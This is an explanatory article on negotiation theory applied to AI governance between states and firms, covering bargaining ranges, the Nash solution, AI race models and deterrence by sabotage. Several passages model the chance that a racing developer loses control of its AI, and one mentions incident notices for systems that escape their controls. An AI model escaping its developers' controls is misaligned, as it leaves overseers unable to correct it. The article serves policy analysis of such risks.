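# Bargaining and agreement among states and firms on AI governance rules

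## Who bargains over AI rules, and the basic terms of negotiation theory

In bargaining over AI governance, governments and companies negotiate rules for building, testing, selling and using artificial intelligence. Many of these rules do not become law, and those that do usually require long negotiation first, because the parties who want a rule can seldom put it into effect without help from the parties who would have to follow it.

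Lax and Sebenius (1986), in *Manager as Negotiator*, define negotiation by four features. The parties depend on one another, their interests conflict at least in part, each can manoeuvre for advantage (by guarding information, for instance), and some joint decision might leave them all better off than acting alone. Their book is about managers, but the description closely fits a government and an AI company. It also helps explain why a government would bargain with a company it could simply command. Lax and Sebenius point out that a serious order works like a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is more likely to succeed the worse the recipient's other options are and the more credible it is that the offer is final. A legislature can order a company to test its models, but the company still holds the models and records and employs most of the people who understand them, so the quality of the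 tests depends on cooperation that an order cannot fully secure.

### The parties and their subjects

National governments have the most tools. They can pass laws, license exports, buy or refuse to buy AI systems, and sign treaties. The United States and China matter most because most frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) are headquartered in one or the other. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, must both adopt them, so much European bargaining takes place inside the EU.

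Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind bargain with governments and, less often, with one another. Chip makers such as Nvidia are also involved because AI depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Governments can block chip shipments more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. International bodies such as the United Nations rarely have much of their own to trade, and mostly supply a meeting place, a draft and a secretariat.

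States and firms bargain over who tests a model before release, for which dangers, and for how long. They also bargain over audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company does what it says it does, and incident notices, which oblige a company or a state to tell others when a system has caused harm or escaped its controls. Governments and chip makers argue about which chips may go to which countries, while armies, police forces and developers argue about permitted uses. Another subject is whether developers should delay or slow the training of more capable models.

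Phrases such as "the United States wants" or "the company wants" are convenient but often wrong. VanGrasstek (2022), in *Skills and Techniques for Trade Negotiators*, a guide for the UN's trade and development body, treats every international negotiation as a domestic one too, in which legislators, companies and civil society groups talk to one another and sometimes across the border. When a negotiator warns that her legislature would never approve a clause, she may be reporting a fact or using a tactic, and the other side cannot tell which without knowing her country's politics.

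### When a deal is possible

In the first edition of *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury told negotiators to work out their "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA) before any talks (Limbury 2023, *From theory to practice*). The BATNA, or more plainly the *alternative to agreement*, is the best a party can do if the talks produce no deal. Fisher and Ury called it "the standard against which any proposed agreement should be measured".

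They described the alternative as what a party can get "without negotiating". *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) shows that this is too narrow, because a party's best alternative to a deal with one partner may be a better deal with another. Some parties also cannot walk away in any useful sense, such as a sole supplier and its only customer. A government and a developer on its soil are in much the same position, because they still have to deal with each other if talks collapse. For such pairs, Sebenius would count as the alternative everything that is likely to follow a refusal, including further talks with the same counterpart. He also objects to the common complaint of having "no BATNA", since something always follows a refusal, even if it is dreadful.

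A party's alternative is what it will do if there is no deal, and its *reservation value* is the worst deal it would accept rather than fall back on that alternative. Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) defines the reservation value as the minimum value that a party would find acceptable. The parties' reservation values together determine the *bargaining range*, the set of deals that every party prefers to its alternative. VanGrasstek gives the example of a watch whose seller will take as little as $18 and whose buyer will pay as much as $28. The range is $10 wide, and both prefer any price inside it to no sale.

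Raiffa notes that in one-issue haggling of this kind the issue is usually money but could just as well be time. So take two governments, A and B, that negotiate over how long a developer must test a model before releasing it. Call the period *t*, in months. Compared with no deal,

- A gains 8 − *t*
- B gains *t* − 3

These numbers could mean that a common rule is worth 8 to A, whose companies lose 1 for each month of delay, while B values each month of testing at 1 and loses a fixed 3 by taking part. Each government measures value in its own units, so a gain of 2 for A is not necessarily as large as a gain of 2 for B.

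A's reservation value is then 8 months and B's is 3, so the bargaining range runs from 3 to 8 months. At *t* = 3, A gains 5 and B gains nothing. At *t* = 8, A gains nothing and B gains 5. At *t* = 2, A would gain 6, but B would lose 1 and would do better to leave.

The range can also be empty. Suppose B's fixed cost rose from 3 to 9. B would now need at least nine months, A would still accept at most eight, and no period would suit both. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a handout for students at MIT, calls this a negative range and says the parties will not settle unless one or both change their reservation values. Reservation values do sometimes change, as in Sebenius's example of a judge who rules against one side on a preliminary motion during talks on an out-of-court settlement.

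A refusal is weak evidence that the bargaining range is empty, because parties refuse for different reasons. Sebenius distinguishes three. A party may hope for a better offer, it may plan to improve its own alternative or worsen the other side's before coming back, or it may think that no acceptable deal looks feasible with this counterpart. Only the third reason is evidence of an empty range, and outsiders can be unable to tell the three apart for months.

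Every gain in the example is measured against having no deal, and sometimes one party decides what happens without a deal. VanGrasstek describes how, in the 1970s and 1980s, some developed countries pressed their trading partners into "voluntary" limits on exports of steel, footwear and cars. The exporters signed because the importers were ready to impose restrictions that might be slightly harsher. Both sides preferred the agreement to the alternative, but the exporters still ended up worse off than before the importers demanded limits. A company that volunteers for audits under threat of a stricter law may be in the same position. Its agreement shows that it preferred the audits to the law, but is little evidence that it wanted either.

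### Creating value and claiming it

Two more terms help describe how good a deal is, beyond whether both sides would sign it. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A deal is *Pareto efficient* when no further Pareto improvement is possible, and all such deals form the Pareto frontier. In Raiffa's plainer terms, an efficient deal leaves no joint gains on the table.

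In the testing example, every period from 3 to 8 months is efficient, because each added month raises B's gain by 1 and lowers A's by 1. Efficiency therefore cannot decide between the 3 months A prefers and the 8 months B prefers. Theorists have proposed rules for choosing a fair point, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, but these rules do not predict what the parties will agree to. *Negotiation Analysis*, a 1992 review of the field, explains that negotiation analysts mostly do not look for a single equilibrium, partly because they do not assume that the parties know all the elements of the game. They study how a move changes the parties' beliefs about the bargaining range.

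The governments cannot create value in this example as it stands, because they are settling only the number of months, and each month just shifts gain from one to the other. Suppose the draft also requires each government to repeat the other's tests, reducing each one's gain by 1. At five months, A's gain drops from 3 to 2 and B's from 2 to 1. Removing the duplicate tests is a Pareto improvement. Negotiation theorists call finding such an improvement *creating value*, and bargaining over the number of months *claiming value*. Adding issues to the negotiation (issue linkage) can also create value if each side concedes what it values less.

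The two activities interfere with each other. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, describes a manoeuvre that fits the example. Without the duplicate tests, a period of 4½ months gives A 3.5 and B 1.5, and a period of 5½ months gives them 2.5 each. Either is better for both governments than the clumsy five-month draft, which gives A 2 and B 1. But A can commit itself to the clumsy draft unless B accepts 4½ months. If B believes this, B does better to give in. If B holds out, the two may end up with the wasteful draft, and an observer who records only whether states "cooperated" would still count it as cooperation. Sebenius criticises much of the scholarship on international cooperation on these grounds, because sorting outcomes into cooperation and defection draws attention away from who got what and from the gains that nobody collected.

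Sharing information causes the same trouble, as one of Lax and Sebenius's cases shows. Les Winston, a metallurgist, has left his employer, Ammetal, and started a firm with a cheaper way of making an alloy. Ammetal sues him, plans a large plant using his process, and demands half of his revenues for ten years. His lawyer thinks he has an even chance of winning in court. Winston has also secretly developed a far better process, which would make the plant obsolete. A joint venture would suit both sides, but Ammetal will think Winston is bluffing about the discovery unless he proves it, and proving it would let Ammetal steal it.

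A friend solves the problem by suggesting that Winston offer Ammetal a 60 per cent royalty on his *existing* operation, more than the half Ammetal now demands, in exchange for a joint venture on the new process and a promise not to build the plant. Only someone who had the new process could afford this offer, so making it would prove that Winston has it. Frontier developers face a similar bind when a safety agreement would require them to show rivals or governments what their models can do, because the facts that would make a good agreement possible are also worth money to competitors.

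Most negotiators settle for something in between. Raiffa distinguishes full, open and truthful exchange from a partial kind, in which the parties tell the truth but keep their reservation values to themselves. He expected the full kind to be a theoretical ideal and was surprised to find real deal-makers often come close to it. But he was describing deals rather than disputes, and talks between rival states over AI have much in common with disputes.

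### The form of a deal

If A and B settle on five months, their agreement still has to take some form. Lax and Sebenius observe that agreements range from a treaty or contract down to a nod, and often aren't formally binding. Five forms matter for AI rules.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | The other member states, by protest, retaliation or withdrawal; a court or panel only if the states have agreed to one |
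| Statute | Everyone within its legal scope, including those who opposed it | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Code | The companies that sign it, or those to which a law applies it | A regulator, where a law gives the code legal effect; otherwise whoever runs the code |
| Voluntary pledge | The company that makes it, usually in reputation only | Customers, staff, investors and the press; occasionally an agency that polices deceptive claims |
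| Parallel unilateral statements | Nobody towards anybody else; each party announces its own policy | Nobody, though each party can reverse its policy if the other does |

An agreement's name doesn't reliably show which row it belongs in. Officials can call a pledge an accord, and a "code" backed by a statute can have more force than a treaty with no means of complaint. The forms also bind different parties. A treaty between A and B binds the two governments, which don't train the models, so each would normally need a domestic law or licence condition before any developer had to wait five months. A statute in A binds developers directly but puts no duty on B.

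Parallel statements, a weak form of agreement, are useful because they are quick to make and need no ratification. But the parties can drop them just as quickly, and a party that expects the other to drop out later may see no point in starting, which is one version of a commitment problem.

### Five questions for judging an agreement

Raiffa's checklist for sizing up a negotiation has more than a dozen entries, among them whether the parties are monolithic, whether threats are possible, whether anyone must ratify the result and whether contracts bind. For judging an agreement on AI, five questions cover most of the ground:

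1. What was each side's alternative?
2. What did the parties trade?
3. Who had to approve the deal?
4. Can anyone check compliance?
5. What conduct changed?

The first two follow from the definitions above. The third is included because negotiators can reach an agreement that later fails. VanGrasstek divides a trade negotiation into seven stages, from preparation at home to implementation, and notes that a cabinet, a legislature or voters in a referendum can still reject a finished text.

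Checking compliance, or verification, is often harder than the text of a rule suggests. Everyone can see when a developer releases a model, but the five months run from the day the developer had a finished model to test, and outsiders may have only the developer's word for that date.

The last question is the easiest to skip. Suppose a government signs the five-month rule when its developers already test for six months. Inspectors would confirm that it has kept its promise from the first day, but no developer has changed what it does. To find out whether an agreement mattered, we have to compare what the parties did with what they would have done without it, which no one can observe.

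## Estimating what each side gets without a deal

A party to a negotiation cannot know its reservation value without some idea of what will happen if the talks fail. When two governments or two companies are both building frontier AI and fail to agree, both will most likely keep building as fast as they think they must. A party that expects to win that race safely has little reason to accept limits, but one that expects the race to end badly for everybody would take almost any deal.

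No AI race has run to its end, so nobody can estimate the result from past cases. Researchers instead use models to work out what follows from assumptions about how dangerous racing is, how much the winner gets and what each side knows, though these models don't predict the outcome.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

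A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, and a larger *µ* makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point in the race by dropping all its precautions, which rarely changes the winner if *µ* is 10 but usually does if *µ* is ½.

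Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected benefit is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has raised the danger by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The benefit and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

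With two teams, *µ* = 1 and maximum enmity, each team picks a safety level of *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent with five teams. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

In the two-team race at maximum enmity, each team wins half the time and its AI then works half the time, so the race is worth ¼ to each. If both could bind themselves to complete safety, each would get ½, a gain of ¼. At half that enmity, the teams are already completely safe without a deal, so a safety agreement would add nothing.

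Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and it cuts corners when the lead is small. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
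|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If teams already know their own, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the danger. When capabilities are private, so that each team knows only its own, only weak teams take big risks, and a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless team can win if the top two are close. As *µ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close. For the same reason, adding teams usually raises the danger but can lower it when capabilities are private and *µ* is large.

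### When it helps to know the rival's strength

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, so a team that is nearly level has a strong incentive to cut safety slightly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less when a parameter called decisiveness is higher. A state half a point ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is 10. Decisiveness is low while nobody quite knows how to build the technology and rises as the remaining steps become clear.

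More decisive races are mostly more dangerous. Publishing capabilities can reduce competition if the states find that they are far apart, but it can also lead them to abandon safety if they find that they are level. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is above about 6. If they are right, two governments that exchange test results would lower the risk while the route to powerful AI is unclear, but might raise it later if the results show that they are level. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

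Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical cases. Sputnik revealed a narrow Soviet lead in space in 1957, and the United States, which had let its own satellite programme drift, launched a satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race. These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and South Africa's rivals had many other reasons not to respond.

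In an extension of the model, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, as they could with a dangerous virus. Each state's own caution then protects it less, and the race becomes riskier the more the loser's conduct affects the chance of disaster.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A simpler model leaves out the capability draw and gives each side one choice. Suppose that two governments, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. If both restrain themselves they share control of advanced AI, worth 5 to each. Sole control is worth 10 and being left behind is worth 0. Any race, by one side or both, ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and a catastrophe also counts as 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

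| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 5, 5 | 0, 10(1 − *p*) |
| **A races** | 10(1 − *p*), 0 | 5(1 − *p*), 5(1 − *p*) |

Racing is always better than restraint if the rival races, since 5(1 − *p*) is more than 0. If the rival is restrained, racing yields 10(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 5 from restraint only if *p* is below ½.

Below ½ the game is therefore a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. Above ½ the game is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

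If both sides expect a race when talks fail, each side's alternative to a deal is worth 5(1 − *p*), which is 4 at *p* = 0.2 and 2 at *p* = 0.6. Sharing control is worth 5, so a bargaining range exists in the prisoner's dilemma too. But at *p* = 0.2 a government would gain by breaking the deal, because it would get 8 instead of 5, while at *p* = 0.6 it would get only 4.

Even in a stag hunt, restraint is risky because the other side may race. A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*. That chance must be at least two-thirds when *p* is 0.6, but only one in four when *p* is 0.8. Both governments also have to see the danger. If A believes that *p* is 0.3, it expects 7 from racing alone, so B can't safely hold back, however dangerous B thinks racing is.

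The example also assumes that catastrophe is no worse than defeat, which favours the case for racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, allows catastrophe to be worse and compares each outcome with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race still becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 per cent. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from old age may value winning very highly. The teacher replied that most people in government don't yet consider that when making decisions.

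Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a more general test. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps its normal pace against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than ½, and acceleration by either one costs both of them *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

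(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game like the stag hunt when the sign points the other way. The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone, before the cost. With *A* = 10, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.2 it comes to 3. If the loser shares enough of the benefits to raise *B* to 6, it falls to 1.2. A promise to share benefits could therefore end the dilemma even if AI became no safer.

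Abraham and colleagues also run the game over many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI looks distant and the normal pace brings better returns in the meantime. But the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat of future punishment, which often deters cheating in repeated games, weakens as that point approaches. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

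### The dispute over whether racing is rational

People who favour racing mostly accept that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and think the risk is small enough to take. At *p* = 0.1 in the example, if the rival holds back, racing yields 9 and holding back yields 5. If the rival races, racing yields 4.5 and holding back yields 0. They also expect the prize to be so large that the loser would have no second chance. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

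Distrust adds to the case for speed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to rebut an argument by Hunter Ash, who thinks that any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and that "there is no pause button". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list further arguments for speed before they reply: safe AGI could cure diseases sooner, and researchers who want to make powerful systems safe may need powerful systems to study.

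Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply with a model in which a state might pause out of self-interest. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both states by *C*, which can be much more than 1. The other inputs are the capability gap and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

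If *C* is low, both states race. At higher values, each pauses if the other does, and at still higher values both pause regardless. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races past it. Under the formulas, for two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses once *C* is above about 1.6, and to a rival that races once *C* is above about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing towards something that may not exist is less attractive.

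These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 15 per cent is an assumption based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster on this scale. A state that "pauses" in the model can also still win, so the moratorium is closer to a promise to develop AI with complete safety than to a promise to stop.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see *C* as higher, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, and the new safety institutes. Concern has clearly spread, but a government can sign a declaration and found an institute without deciding that the harm from losing control would outweigh the gain from winning. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute,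 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a different route and grant the other side's assumptions for much of their argument. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint pays each side 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0, and then revise the payoffs in steps:

- They cut mutual racing from 2 to 1. A race would bring several separate dangers, including preventive war and misuse by whoever controls the AI, and research that makes AI obey its makers would not remove these. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which help little if nobody can afford to stop when a model fails.
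- They cut racing alone from 4 to 3. A winner may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and rivals can steal a model or sabotage the project before it gets that far.
- They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the danger while also keeping a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

The result is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of the numbers matters. A sceptic would look hardest at the last step, which raises the value of restraint to 5. A negotiator who thinks the rival would cheat on any agreement has no reason to make that change, and without it restraint only ties with racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, arguing that such certainty is unrealistic because a state that races gives its rival a reason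 to race too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals who care about survival have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. Supporters of racing who expect such an advantage therefore can't easily claim that the race is safe.

Racing may still be rational in some cases. At Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent, racing alone yields 8.5 in the example, and restraint beats it only if a catastrophe counts as worse than about −23, or more than twice as bad as sole control is good. Many people would say that human extinction is far worse than that, but a leader who expects something milder, or puts the probability at 1 or 2 per cent, could still prefer to race. The models refute the common claim that competition by itself forces both sides to race, because that conclusion holds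 only if they also think the danger is low, take a mild view of catastrophe or firmly believe that the rival will race anyway.

### Moves that change the alternative

A government can change what each side would get without a deal. Abraham and colleagues mention that successive US administrations have used export controls to keep advanced technology from competitors. Suppose that A controls the best chips and stops selling them to B, which raises A's chance of winning a mutual race from 50 to 80 per cent. At *p* = 0.2, the race is then worth 6.4 to A and 1.6 to B, instead of 4 to each. A would refuse an equal split, which gives it only 5. A range of deals still exists, because the two together get 10 if they agree and 8 if they race, but A must receive at least 6.4.

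A bigger lead doesn't always make the weaker side more willing to settle. If one state in Roussel and colleagues' model would win 80 per cent of the time at equal safety, the laggard honours a mutual pause only when *C* is above about 3.1, compared with 1.6 for equal states, because cutting corners is its main hope of catching up. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, by contrast, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report the other half of that result, that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* describes a trade in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Whether this prevents a race also depends on the size of the gap.

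Leads can also shrink quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means protection against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A government that bargains as though its lead were permanent may overestimate what it would get without a deal.

Threats of sabotage reduce the payoff from racing. At *p* = 0.2, racing alone has an expected payoff of 8, but this falls to 4 if the rival has an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving the racer with nothing. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, even though the two sides have no agreement and AI is no safer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of this kind, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, states would hold back from pursuing superintelligence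 because rivals would otherwise derail their projects through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, a physical strike.

Threats to attack each other's AI projects could replace an agreement for a time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and smaller projects are harder to find and hit. If projects become well protected against hackers, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, which one side may launch because of a false report. Each side must also know in advance what would provoke an attack, and both must believe the threat, so deterrence needs much of the shared understanding that a treaty would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should try deterrence.

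The danger of war affects what each side gets without a deal, even if nobody plans for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A negotiator who counts only the chance of losing control of AI will therefore set *p* too low.

States can also improve their alternatives without threatening anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. In the example, these measures raise the value of being left behind above 0. A government with less to fear from failed talks could hold out for better terms, but it would also lose less by trusting a rival that turned out to be racing.

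### Why parties misstate their alternatives

Each side has to guess what the other would get without a deal, and each has reasons to mislead. A government with a weak programme may exaggerate its strength to get better terms. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Moscow hoped that the Americans would believe they were hopelessly behind and give way. But the Soviets never demonstrated the strength they claimed, and the Americans responded by building faster. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than a thousand.

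A government with a strong programme may prefer to hide it to avoid alarming others into competing, as South Africa did with its nuclear weapons programme. Estimates can also be wrong without deceit. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

With AI, parties can also misstate how dangerous they think a race would be. Suppose A privately puts *p* at 0.6, so a mutual race is worth only 2 to it. If A claims to put *p* at 0.2, it can insist that a race is worth 4 and refuse any deal that gives it less. But if A really put *p* at 0.2, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever B did. If B thinks A is sincere, B's best reply is therefore to race too, even if B itself puts *p* at 0.6 and would have kept a pact with a partner it thought feared a race.

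## Finding terms that both sides prefer, and dividing the gain

If neither side bluffs and each knows the other's alternative, both can see the bargaining range, but they still have to choose one deal inside it. In the testing example, where A gains 8 − *t* and B gains *t* − 3 from *t* months of testing, they must choose a length between 3 and 8 months.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect from a negotiation if each fully knew the other's preferences. He left out offers and counter-offers altogether. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one settlement meets them all:

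1. No other available deal would make both parties better off.
2. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
3. If the parties would pick a certain deal from a long list, they would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it.
4. A change in the units in which one party measures its gains does not change the deal.

The deal that meets these conditions maximises the product of the two governments' gains over their alternatives. For A and B the product is (8 − *t*)(*t* − 3). It rises from 0 at 3 months to 6.25 at 5½ months and falls back to 0 at 8 months. The Nash solution is therefore 5½ months, which gives each government a gain of 2.5.

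Whether the two gains are equal depends on the units. If B counted in units half the size, its gain would be 2(*t* − 3), or 5 at 5½ months. The product of the gains would double everywhere but still peak at 5½. A rule that gave both sides equal numerical gains would move the period to about 4.7 months, just because B had changed its units. Governments have no common unit for safety and delay, so it is an advantage of Nash's formula that changing the units doesn't change the period.

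The condition about shorter lists is more open to dispute. If testing finds nothing new after six months, B gains nothing from a seventh or eighth, and its largest possible gain falls from 5 to 3. Nash's answer stays at 5½ months, because the parties would not have chosen the deals that became worse for B. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and reached a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Here that is about 4.9 months, which gives each party 62.5 per cent. A wants less testing, so it would presumably prefer this solution.

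### Leverage and added issues

Since the Nash solution starts from the parties' alternatives, it shows what happens to the terms when an alternative changes. Here A's gain, B's gain and the resulting deal follow from five different situations:

| Situation | A's gain | B's gain | Bargaining range | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 − *t* | *t* − 3 | 3 to 8 months | 5.5 months |
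| A's alternative improves by 2 | 6 − *t* | *t* − 3 | 3 to 6 months | 4.5 months |
| B's alternative worsens by 2 | 8 − *t* | *t* − 1 | 1 to 8 months | 4.5 months |
| A's alternative improves by 6 | 2 − *t* | *t* − 3 | None | None |
| A's alternative improves by 6 and A adds chips | 1 − *t* | *t* | 0 to 1 month | 0.5 months |

When A's alternative improves by 2, A gets a period one month shorter, even though it never uses the alternative. A can get the same reduction by making B's alternative worse by 2, for instance by threatening to restrict trade. But improving its own alternative narrows the range of mutually acceptable periods to three months, while threatening B widens it to seven. A negotiator who fears that talks might collapse by accident therefore has an unpleasant reason to prefer threats, provided that B believes them and doesn't retaliate.

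A better alternative to a deal gives a side leverage, but if the alternative becomes too good, no terms are left that both sides will accept. If A's alternative improves by 5, the only period both will accept is 3 months. If it improves by 6, A will accept at most 2 months while B still needs at least 3, so no deal is possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that states' incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next. A moderate lead gets the leader better terms, but a leader far enough ahead has nothing to gain from a rule on testing alone.

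At that point A can add another issue. Suppose it offers B access to advanced chips, and A loses 1 by doing so while B gains 3. The package reopens a range from 0 to 1 month, because B gains 2 more than A loses and the gap between the two governments was only 1. If the chips were worth 1.5 to B, the range would stay empty.

Nash gives a simple example of the same principle. Bill and Jack each own a few goods and have no money. Jack's pen is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If they negotiated over one object at a time, they would trade nothing, because giving up any object is a loss to its owner. If they negotiate over all the goods together, the trades that maximise the product of their gains give Bill a gain of 12 and Jack 5.

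Linking issues can also produce an agreement that doesn't serve the original purpose of the talks. In the chip deal, the Nash solution gives B chips and A a common rule, but it sets testing at two weeks, which would disappoint someone who wanted careful testing. A's loss from letting B have the chips must also include the effects on A of whatever B gains from them. If the chips make B a stronger rival and A's true loss is more than 2, there are again no terms that both sides prefer to no agreement.

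### Power on the Pareto frontier

In "Life on the Pareto Frontier", a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that coordination would benefit them but disagree about which efficient arrangement to adopt. He argued that national power decides the outcome, even when every state gains. Krasner saw this disagreement as the main difficulty, rather than the poor information and weak institutions that scholars of international cooperation often study as obstacles to joint gains.

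Suppose two governments, A and B, want a common format for reports on AI tests. A's format is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, B's format is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and two separate formats are worth nothing to either. Once they agree on a format, neither has any reason to cheat, so they don't need inspectors or penalties. But if they choose A's, B would still much prefer its own. If A has the bigger market and adopts its format first, B does best by following. Krasner pointed out that powerful states can also decide who takes part, or change what the others gain from each choice.

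His cases differ in whether a strong state needed other states. States never agreed on rules for radio broadcasting across borders or for observing other countries from satellites, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did create rules for telecommunications and dividing up radio frequencies, because no state could settle those matters alone, and the rules later changed as national power changed. On this reasoning, a state with a large lead in AI is more likely to accept rules about incidents in foreign laboratories than rules about its own releases, because it cannot learn about those incidents alone.

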